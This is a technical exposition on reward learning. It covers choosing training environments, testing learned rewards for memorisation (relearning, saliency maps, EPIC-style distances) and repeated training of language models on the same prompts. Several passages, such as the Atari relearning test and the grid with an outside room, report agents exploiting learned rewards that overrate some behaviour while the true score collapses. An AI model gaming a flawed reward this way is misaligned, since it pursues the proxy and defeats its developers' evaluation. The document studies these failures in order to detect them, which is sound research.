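The comparison at 50 trajectories does not show whether the learner with one maze simply needed more data. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore varied the number of trajectories in the continuous maze and averaged the results over five runs.

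With chosen mazes, the learner moved to a new maze after every five trajectories. Its score across the 20 demonstration mazes rose to about 65 after 25 trajectories from five mazes, then levelled off. With the original maze alone, AIRL did not improve significantly as the number of trajectories grew, and it scored 33 after 50 trajectories, about half the score with twice the data.

A plot of the learned reward suggests why. In the original maze, the expert always collected the right target first, then the middle, then the left. The reward learned from that maze was high for collecting the targets in this order, although the order has no value in itself. If a wall blocked the right target, the reward penalised the agent for collecting either of the others. The reward learned from chosen mazes favoured no particular order and still encouraged the agent to collect whichever targets it could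 reach.

This is mainly underdetermination, though Kleine Buening and colleagues call it overfitting. Another trajectory from the same maze shows the same order, so it cannot reveal whether the demonstrator wants to reach the targets or to follow that sequence. This ambiguity, which the single-environment theorem describes, explains why the curve was flat from the start instead of rising slowly.

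Instability in the algorithm could also have contributed to the flat curve by preventing it from using more data, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the version with several mazes uses the same kind of learning and did improve. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that AIRL and similar methods were unstable in their experiments. This may explain why the version with several mazes stopped improving at 65. By then, the learner had seen only a quarter of the available mazes, and five more made little difference.

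This result comes from one algorithm on one task, with five runs. But Villin, Freihaut and colleagues also kept the total number of trajectories fixed, and they found an even larger benefit from spreading them over several small random environments.

### Choosing environments for comparisons

A single environment can limit what comparisons reveal about a reward, just as it can with demonstrations. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, consider a delivery robot that must learn which surfaces its owner wants it to avoid. If every route on the map is paved, no choice between two routes reveals anything about asphalt. Their method changes the map, for instance by turning part of the shortest route into asphalt, and then has the owner choose between two routes.

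The method picks questions by information gain, the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the reward. A choice between two routes gives at most one bit. It gives close to one bit if half of the learner's beliefs firmly predict one answer and half the other, and nothing if they all predict the same answer equally strongly.

To find a good question, the program samples possible rewards from its current probability distribution over rewards and keeps a few that differ widely. It plans the best trajectory for each reward and selects the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to give the most information. It then repeats this in other simulated environments, using the results so far to choose which settings to try next. The person sees only the most informative pair from all the environments tried.

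Tung and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with ten simulated users, each with a different true reward. The environment settings were the wind for a lunar lander, the positions of objects on a table over which a robot arm carries coffee, and the road surfaces for the delivery robot. The correlation between learned and true rewards, measured over a grid of possible feature values, reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the delivery robot. It passed 0.95 after four questions for the lander and after ten for the table.

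A comparison method in the style of Christiano and colleagues levelled off at about 0.6. It used questions about the current best policy and small variations on it in a fixed environment, and after roughly eight questions it could no longer find informative ones. Its curve resembles the flat AIRL curve, but the method also differs from Tung and colleagues' method in how it generates trajectories. To separate the effect of trajectory generation from that of environment choice, Tung and colleagues kept their way of generating trajectories and removed only the choice of environments. The reward then became less accurate or took longer to learn on every task.

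They also replaced the search for environments with random selection, which could try as many environments as the search did. Random selection did worse, except for the delivery robot, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. Those trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they covered more combinations of surfaces than sensible routes do.

People found such trajectories harder to judge. In one study, 25 participants each answered six questions per task and method. Tung and colleagues told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, to provide a true reward for comparison. The table gives the median correlations.

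| Method | Table | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Current best policy, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The differences between the first method and the others were all statistically significant, except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also gave questions from the chosen environments a higher median rating for ease of choosing, 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random ones and 5 for the fixed environment.

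A learned reward's correlation with the true reward does not determine its held-out regret. A reward that correlates at 0.78 with the true one may still select the right route on most maps, or it may be wrong about the one surface that decides every route. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. If the list leaves out the colour of the goals, the learner cannot mistake green for the goal, but it also cannot learn a preference that depends on colour.

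### A teacher who already knows the reward

The two learners above choose environments without knowing the true reward. Larian and colleagues study a teacher who knows the true reward and the transition rules of every training environment, and who wants to convey the reward to a learner with as little effort as possible.

Each piece of feedback gives the learner one or more inequalities about the reward weights. The teacher lists every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could supply, then looks for a small collection that covers the list. This is a set-cover problem, which the teacher solves approximately by repeatedly choosing whatever covers the most remaining inequalities.

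Suppose the list has five inequalities. Maze 1 can supply the first three, maze 2 the third and fourth, and maze 3 the fourth and fifth. The teacher first picks maze 1, which covers the most. Maze 3 would then add two inequalities and maze 2 only one, so the teacher picks maze 3 and completes the list without maze 2. The teacher then repeats the procedure within the chosen mazes to pick individual demonstrations or comparisons. This greedy approach avoids checking every combination, but it does not always find the smallest selection.

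Larian and colleagues generated 50 environments in each of two families, 6-by-6 grids and mazes with lava. All environments in a family shared the same true reward. The researchers set aside ten environments (20%) in each family for testing and repeated the whole experiment ten times. For comparison, a second teacher drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random across the training environments.

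In the plain grids, rewards from the greedy teacher had zero held-out regret with all four types of feedback. In the lava mazes, their regret was close to zero. The random teacher's rewards had substantially higher regret in the grids and some regret in the lava mazes. But a map of one set of 50 lava mazes shows an average regret of 0.188 for emergency stops, even under the greedy teacher, compared with zero for the other three types of feedback.

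The random teacher did not fail for lack of environments, since it used more of them in every case:

| Feedback | Grids: greedy | Grids: random | Lava mazes: greedy | Lava mazes: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The quality of the learned reward depended on which environments the teacher used and what it asked about in them. For example, two random trajectories through a lava maze rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so most random comparisons gave no information about lava. Emergency stops tended to come just before the agent entered lava, and with random selection they led to better rewards than comparisons did, even though comparisons are more informative when their number is unlimited.

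These numbers also suggest that the budgets were tiny. If the random teacher drew evenly from the 40 training environments, it would typically need only five or six draws to visit 5.2 of them, and about 19 to visit 15. With a few hundred pieces of feedback, random selection might have caught up. The study has no teacher restricted to a single environment, so it compares good and bad ways of using several environments and does not measure the benefit of using more than one.

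Larian and colleagues also report that the greedy teacher covered all the inequalities and the random teacher only a small fraction. The greedy teacher continues until it has covered them all, which sets the budget for both teachers, so the difference is less impressive than it sounds.

The main limitation is that the teacher needs the true reward to know the direction of each inequality, and anyone who could write that reward down would not need reward learning. The results are more useful as an estimate of what is possible. In these small worlds, a handful of well-chosen environments gave as much information about the reward as all 40 training environments. A learner that does not know the reward has to find those environments by trial, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

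### What a new environment costs

Whether adding an environment is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to obtain compared with more feedback, and assumptions about this differ across the three studies. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the expert's time as the scarce resource and let the learner pick freely from simulated environments. Larian and colleagues treat environments as scarcer than feedback. Their teacher first minimises the number of environments and only then the amount of feedback, so it prefers fewer environments however much more feedback that requires. For Tung and colleagues, a new environment is a computer simulation that the participant looks at, so it takes computing time but hardly any human effort.

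In the continuous maze, learning from 25 trajectories across five mazes gave a score of about 65, while learning from 50 trajectories in one maze gave 33. The five-maze option needs four more mazes but 25 fewer trajectories, so it takes less work if setting up a maze is less work than collecting about six trajectories. Otherwise, using a single maze takes less work but gives a much worse score, and its flat curve gives no reason to think that more trajectories from that maze would close the gap.

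Small changes to a physical robot's surroundings can create a new environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that moving objects or adding obstacles takes little effort, and that a different car or time of day counts as a different environment for a driving task. The designer can also build a few new environments in each round instead of preparing them all in advance. But small changes help only if they alter what the expert does. For example, rearranging the furniture in a house with no stairs or lift will not show how a person weighs one against the other.

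The type of feedback also affects how many environments are needed, and feedback that is easier to give may require more of them. Pressing a stop button takes less skill than demonstrating a task, but in the lava mazes the greedy teacher needed 12 environments with emergency stops and only 5.5 with demonstrations.

Choosing environments well takes extra computation, because the learner has to work out how its policies would perform in each candidate. For every candidate environment, the AIRL version trains one policy for the shared reward and another for each earlier estimate. That comes to 70 policies over five rounds with five candidates each, and 540 over ten rounds with ten candidates each, as in the continuous maze. For the simulated robots, a full search took between half a day and a day on one machine. Tung and colleagues also name the computation required as a limitation of their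 method.

Random selection needs none of this computation, and it did as well as choosing environments on the hopper and the half-cheetah. It is a reasonable default when environments are plentiful and most differ in ways that matter. Choosing is most justified when each demonstration is hard to collect, or when only an unusual environment would reveal the preference, as in the small maze where eight random layouts still missed some of the goals.

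## Tests that reveal whether a learned reward has memorised

A learned reward can predict a person's choices accurately on held-out clips and still train a bad agent, as in the earlier example of the overrated lava square. If the reward there is 10 too high but the square appears only once in 10,000 steps of the data, the average error is 0.001 per step. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a small enough test error guarantees low regret. But however small an error the designer chooses to accept, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. A useful test therefore has to include situations that the data cover poorly.

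### Training new agents on a frozen reward

Relearning requires a frozen reward, enough computing time to train several new agents, and some way to evaluate them. Researchers score the agents with the true reward in experiments, but elsewhere a person has to watch them.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on the half-cheetah, the simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. They varied only the original agent's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, so the 50 relearning runs per setting cover only ten independent rewards.

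With more training, the original agents scored higher and the new agents scored lower. Choosing rewards using only the original agents' scores would have selected the ones that were worst for relearning.

McKinney and colleagues blame a shortage of bad running in the comparisons, and the data fit this explanation. The clips from a run with 8 million steps were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a run with 1 million steps ranged from bad running to good. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not test whether the new agents recovered when clips of bad running were added to the larger-budget data.

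The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. Longer training there helped both the original and the new agents at first, then made no difference. The new agents did slightly better than the originals. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original agent either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. In either case, the learned reward is unlikely to work for one agent and not the other.

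A larger grid, 20 by 20 squares, did produce failures. A wall with a narrow gap divided it into an inside room, where the agent was supposed to stay, and an outside room. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. The network had assigned high rewards to some outside squares without any basis in the data, and the new agents went to them.

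An ensemble of five networks removed the failures. Each network was trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the agent received the average of their normalised scores. Every new agent then did at least as well as its original, while the originals' scores barely changed. Averaging helps because it shrinks the largest errors. As a rough calculation, if a network's errors on 200 outside squares are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the largest will typically be about 2.7. For the average of five such networks, it will be about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the reward for staying inside.

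Averaging can't remove an error that all five networks share. If every goal in the training maze is green, all five may reward green squares instead of goals, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

An earlier relearning test, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, covered nine games. It froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward model's scores rose while the game's own score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly. When feedback continued during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad once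 it became common, and failures of this kind did not persist.

Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) tested AIRL in the continuous maze that Fu and colleagues had used. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same AIRL rewards in the same maze scored −27 and −31. A reward learned from comparisons passed this test, as new agents trained on it scored −5.6.

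A low score in a relearning test can also mean that the new agent's training failed. The designer can check this by training some agents on a reward known to be right, with the same algorithm and budget. Both tests need several runs because results vary from one run to the next. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests a reward that a search program had built from generic events, using 20 new agents on a task left out of the search. Four of the 20 solved it, while none of 20 did with each of three baselines. But 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from 6% to 44%, and the evidence for transfer comes from that single task.

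Relearning can't detect underdetermination if the new agents train in the original environment. A new agent rewarded for green squares will walk to the green goal in the training maze, as the old one did.

### Inspecting the reward and altering the scene

Researchers can inspect a learned reward to find the features it depends on, without needing a new agent or the true reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, inspected networks trained directly on the correct reward for each step of an expert's play. These data are better than human feedback, so any faults the inspection found can't come from noisy or biased judgements.

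In the simplest test, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network received images from before and after each move. It needed both to compute the reward, because an agent that reaches the goal hides it, leaving only the earlier image to show where the goal was. In training, the network's output closely matched the true reward.

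Michaud and colleagues then calculated how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and plotted the results as a saliency map. The output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that the network had learned to give 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This rule works in the training environment because the block disappears only when the agent covers it.

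They checked the guess by drawing scenes that could not occur in training:

| Altered scene | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | negative |

The wrong rule was harmless in one new environment, which had goals in both corners. There, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. New agents trained on this learned reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

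For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the reward changed. In Breakout the ball mattered most. In Seaquest it was the score display, which changes at the moment a point is scored, so the network could predict the reward without learning anything about the game. (Breakout updates its display one step too late for this. The 2018 Atari experiments had already blacked out the score as a precaution.)

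Hiding the score made the learned reward for Seaquest much noisier. The average for new agents trained on that reward fell from 712 to 540, but the average for agents trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934. Hiding the score apparently made the game harder to learn with any reward, so the drop to 540 is weak evidence against the learned one.

A saliency map shows what a learned reward's output is sensitive to, but not whether that sensitivity would change an agent's behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes all the outputs without affecting any decisions, but a tiny change can alter what the agent does if it swaps the best and second-best outcomes. Testing the reward on altered scenes gives better evidence, but someone has to think of the right alteration. Michaud and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong may create a false sense of security.

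### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is available, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two rewards can differ in scale or by potential-based shaping and still lead to the same best policies. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores these differences.

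EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one step, or transition. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a chosen collection, and E is the average over these draws. Shaping cancels because the averages shift along with the reward. If the potential of s rises by 1, the reward R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), and subtracting that average adds the 1 back. The term with s′ works similarly, and the last term removes any constant offset.

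The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC can reveal differences that relearning in the training environment would miss. On a 3-by-3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same route as long as every move succeeds, and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. If the floor is slippery, a detour away from a cliff is worthwhile only under the second reward.

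The result depends on which transitions the tester chooses. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward named Mirage for the continuous maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from three sources, and the true score of new agents trained on it.

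| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture of both | New agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage trains the worst agents, but it looks almost perfect when tested on the expert's transitions because the expert never goes near the spot where its reward is wrong. Random actions rarely reach that spot either. A mixture of expert and random actions does reach it, because it gets around the wall like the expert and then wanders off. A reward that is accurate only along the demonstrated route would also look good on the expert's transitions, for the same reason.

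Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, even in environments with different transition rules, as long as the chosen transitions cover what the best policies do there. The limit can be very loose. For a maze with 100 squares, four moves and a discount factor of 0.9, sampling all transitions uniformly can give a limit of up to 16 × 40,000 × 10 = 6.4 million times the distance, before allowing for the size of the reward. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC gives no general bound on the share of the available reward that an agent might lose, and that a large distance doesn't guarantee high worst-case regret. McKinney and colleagues saw a mild case of the second result in their 10-by-10 grid, where the distance began to grow after 400,000 training steps but new agents did no worse.

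EPIC averages over random pairs of states, so it includes transitions such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward network has never seen these transitions and may score them arbitrarily. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random states with states that a model of the environment predicts the agent could reach from s and s′. On a simulated robot arm, new agents averaged 82 with one learned reward and 33 with another. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one), whereas the new distance, DARD, correctly put it further away (0.064 against 0.050).

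DARD gains this accuracy by assuming that the transition rules will stay the same, which makes it less suitable for detecting memorised layouts. If a wall blocks a move in the training maze, DARD largely leaves that move out because it is impossible there, but it may be the move that matters once the wall is gone. EPIC includes the move, but the learned reward for it may be noise.

EPIC also becomes less reliable when transitions are missing from the data. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but a walker who moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) took a constant reward in a world with eight states and added random shaping, which EPIC should remove completely. With all transitions available, the standardised value of one step was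 always the same. With a third of them missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. Their own distance, SRRD, takes its averages from transitions that occur in the data and was more stable.

### Asking people to rank trajectories

All these distances require the true reward, which a designer who needs reward learning does not have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use human rankings instead. A person says which of two trajectories is better, and the tester checks whether that trajectory also scores higher under the reward. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 8 agreements out of 10 give 0.6. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants chose a reward that trained good agents 41% more often when they had access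 to this score.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the same score, with a known reward in place of the person, because training agents in its environments would take too many resources. Its other argument for the score is that it covers the ranking of all trajectories, not only the best ones, but this is also a weakness. A reward that ranks 100 trajectories perfectly, except that it moves the worst one to the top, gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong and scores 0.96, but an agent trained on it would aim for the worst trajectory. If all the trajectories come from the maze with green goals, a reward for green squares scores a perfect 1.

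### Testing in more than one environment

Robotics researchers often judge a learned reward either by how much true reward the robot collects or, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, by how far the learned weights are from the true ones, usually measured as the angle between them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) argue in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that neither measure is reliable on its own.

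Their example is a vehicle whose user cares equally about short routes and smooth ones, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are at the same angle from the true weights. On one trip, the first estimate loses 0.08 of reward and the second loses 0.52. On a trip to another destination, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. The angle can't distinguish the two estimates, and choosing between them by the reward collected on one trip gives the worse estimate for the other trip.

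Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a small angle between the learned and true weights puts no limit on the lost reward, unless the weights are exactly proportional. They also prove that weights with near-perfect performance in a training environment can earn a relative reward close to zero in some test environment. In three simulated robot tasks, they used randomly drawn weights in place of learned ones and measured the correlation between reward collected in training and in test environments. The average correlation was 0.44 for the vehicle, 0.48 for a driving task and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. For some users and environments it was negative.

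The recommended test uses several environments, possibly chosen to be difficult, because random mazes can easily miss a rare fault such as the shortcut through lava. Even if the mazes include the fault, the average held-out regret may still look low, so it makes sense to report the worst case too.

### A protocol for the maze

When a designer has learned a reward from comparisons in one maze, any faults may come from accidents of the sample or from underdetermination. The designer can tell which by collecting more feedback from the same maze. If this corrects the faults, they came from the sample, because more feedback from the same maze can't resolve underdetermination.

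Take two faulty rewards for the maze where every goal is green and nothing else is, with the nearest goal 4 steps from the start. The first is right about the goals but gives +2 for each step on a lava square 2 steps away, which no clip happened to show. The second rewards green squares and is right about lava. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the best policy for the learned reward in the training maze, and have someone judge it. In a small maze the calculation is exact, so a bad result can't come from failed training. In a larger environment, several relearning runs take its place.
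2. Collect new comparisons in the same maze, including clips of whatever that policy did. Learn the reward again and repeat the first step.
3. List the features that might matter and work out which rewards would fit every possible comparison in the training maze, using the half-spaces of Larian and colleagues. Then look for a new maze in which two of these rewards recommend different routes. Here, a maze with a blue goal 4 steps away and a green dead end 3 steps away will do.
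4. Test the learned reward in the new maze. Add one comparison from there and learn again. As a control, add one more comparison from the training maze instead.

With the true reward at +1 for a goal and −1 for each step on lava, and a discount factor of 0.9, the regrets would be:

| | Reward with the lava error | Reward for green |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze, original data | 8.76 | 0 |
| Training maze, new comparisons from it | 0 | 0 |
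| New maze, same data | 0 | 0.66 |
| New maze, one more comparison from the training maze | 0 | 0.66 |
| New maze, one comparison from the new maze | 0 | 0 |

Of the 8.76, the agent loses 0.66 by not going to the goal and 8.1 by standing on lava forever. The informative comparison in the new maze is between the green dead end and an ordinary corridor. The person rates them as equal, so green must be worth nothing. This assumes error-free feedback and a learner that considers only these features. With real people, the designer would need more comparisons and should repeat each step with different random samples of the data.

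When a neural network learns from images, nobody can list all the features in step 3, so the designer has to guess what to change. Saliency maps can suggest candidates. The control in step 4 still works, because it compares equal amounts of feedback from the old and the new environment. If neither kind of feedback reduces the regret, the problem is probably elsewhere, such as in the training algorithm or in the assumptions about how the person makes choices.

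## Language models trained many times on the same prompts or tasks

Developers often train a language model on the same prompts many times, much as researchers trained agents on the same mazes in the earlier experiments. Each prompt corresponds to a level. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, each reinforcement learning episode consists of one customer prompt, one response and one score.

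The comparison with the maze agents has limits. Those agents learned everything they could do from their training levels, whereas a language model already has broad knowledge from pretraining, and further training may only bring out skills it already has. A prompt also has no layout, and the model's output doesn't change the task, so there is no route to memorise, though the model may memorise an answer. Language models that operate a website or a simulated household are closer to the maze agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines their environments in the same terms, as states, actions, transition rules and rewards.

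The source of the reward also affects which models can memorise. InstructGPT's reward model learns from human comparisons and can memorise them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, for instance by comparing the answer to a maths problem with a stored one. The program isn't trained, so only the policy can memorise, though the check may still reward the wrong thing.

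### Comparisons that share a prompt

To collect comparisons quickly, the InstructGPT researchers asked people to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

One reason is that what looks like one pass over the data repeats each response. With nine responses, each appears in eight comparisons, so the reward model trains on it eight times. The 36 comparisons also are not independent, and treating them as if they were is the same mistake as treating runs in one building as independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits.

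The researchers fixed this by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same training update and averaging their losses:

loss for one prompt = −(average over pairs of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred response in a pair, y₂ is the other one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), so this is again the Bradley-Terry model. The network scores each response only once per update. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on validation data improved considerably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out a second benefit of the averaging, without which a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

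Batching stops the hidden repetition but adds no new evidence about any prompt. Suppose people rank nine stories about a frog, and only the best three happen to mention a pond. A reward model could fit many of those comparisons by scoring any frog story with a pond highly. Testing the model on held-out prompts would not expose this shortcut if it applies only to frog stories, but testing it on new responses to the same prompt would, if they included a bad story with a pond.

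Later reports disagree about how much repeated training on the same data harms reward models. According to *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model of that name, reward models memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second epoch (a second pass over the same data). The developers therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on a separate set of about 350,000 better ones. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a second epoch improved the accuracy of reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in some configurations, and a third brought no strong benefit in any. Differences in data and learning rates may explain the disagreement. A second epoch repeats both prompts and responses, so neither result shows which repetition causes the harm.

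### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single maths problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, so the model answered it 1,024 times per training step. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

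The problem they examined most closely is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the stored answer is 12.8. Before any training, the smallest Qwen model in the study could usually complete every step except the last, and 58% of its responses ended with 12.7. The table shows average percentage scores on six maths benchmarks after training on the sail problem or on a set of 1,209 problems that includes it.

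| Model | Before | Sail problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Training on a geometry problem worked slightly better than training on the sail problem. It raised the smaller Qwen model's average to 35.7 and its score on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6. Training on the 1,209 problems also gave 73.6 on MATH500. All these scores slightly overstate the benefit of training, because Wang and colleagues picked the point in each run with the best average on the same benchmarks.

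The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. Of 14 problems tried singly, 12 raised the smaller Qwen model's MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two almost never produced a reward, because one had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard for the model. The subject of the problem hardly predicted which subjects improved. The model scored 66% on number theory after training on one number theory problem and 82% after training on a precalculus problem.

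Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The average test score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

It may seem odd that a model can still learn from a problem that it has already solved. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each response against the others in its group of eight:

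advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups contain a mistake, or roughly ten of the 128 groups in a batch. Wang and colleagues also added an entropy bonus, a term that favours varied output, so the model keeps making some mistakes. Without this bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150.

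The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million responses to the sail problem, its reasoning on that problem began to degenerate. By step 1,860 it was mixing the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. Yet its reasoning on test problems remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500.

By contrast, the agents that trained on ten mazes failed in new ones. The garbled text shows that training had distorted the model's behaviour on one prompt, but the model's success did not depend on that prompt. A likely reason is that the model had already learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, since it could hardly have learned number theory from training on sail pressures alone.

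### Existing skill, better format or familiar questions

Several experiments by Wang and colleagues support the view that training mostly brings out skills the model already has. The table compares ways of changing the smaller Qwen model.

| Change to the model | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Worked sail problem shown in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus alone, 20 steps without any reward | 63.4 | 25.0 |
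| Reward for a readable final answer, right or wrong | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Reward for the correct cube root of 2,048 | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Reward for the correct answer to the sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |

Showing the worked problem in the prompt produced close to half of the average gain. For the larger Qwen model, it produced most of the gain, raising the average from 22.4 to 37.4, compared with 40.2 after training. A prompt doesn't change the network, so the model must already have the skill that the example brings out.

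Much of the improvement also came from format. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of the responses ended in repetition, which can keep the model from reaching an answer. Rewarding any readable answer, even a wrong one, produced two thirds of the average gain. The remaining third required both a reward for correct answers and a rich enough problem, since training on the cube root alone did little better than the format reward.

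Putting answers in boxes more reliably can't explain the whole change. Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, boxed or not, and by this measure accuracy rose from 35.8% to 74.6%. The repetition problem is still a possible explanation, because a response that never reaches its answer fails under either measure.

A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark questions were already in the pretraining data. Contamination alone would not make scores rise, because the model had the same pretraining before and after training. But training could have brought out remembered answers instead of mathematical skill. The most useful evidence comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which sets new problems every year. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large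 Language Models* (2025) notes that the 2024 problems may have appeared in some models' pretraining data, while the 2025 problems came out too late to be in the pretraining data of the models it tests. Those models include another Qwen2.5 model.

In the one-problem experiment, the smaller Qwen model improved by 8.7 points on AIME 2024 and by 2.5 on AIME 2025. The larger one improved by 11.7 and 4.1. Contamination could explain the larger gains on the 2024 exam, but so could harder problems in 2025. Each exam has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. However, showing the larger model the worked sail problem doubled its AIME 2025 score from 6.7 to 13.3, which is some evidence against contamination because the model probably couldn't have remembered the 2025 answers.

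The evidence therefore favours existing skill and format as the main explanations for the Qwen models' gains, though contamination may also have contributed to their scores on older benchmarks. Llama's small gain suggests that the effect depends heavily on what a model learned beforehand.

### How often problems can repeat

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repetition more directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, keeping the total amount of training data fixed while using fewer distinct problems and repeating each one more often. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to performance on held-out problems, but they saw clear overfitting at 100.

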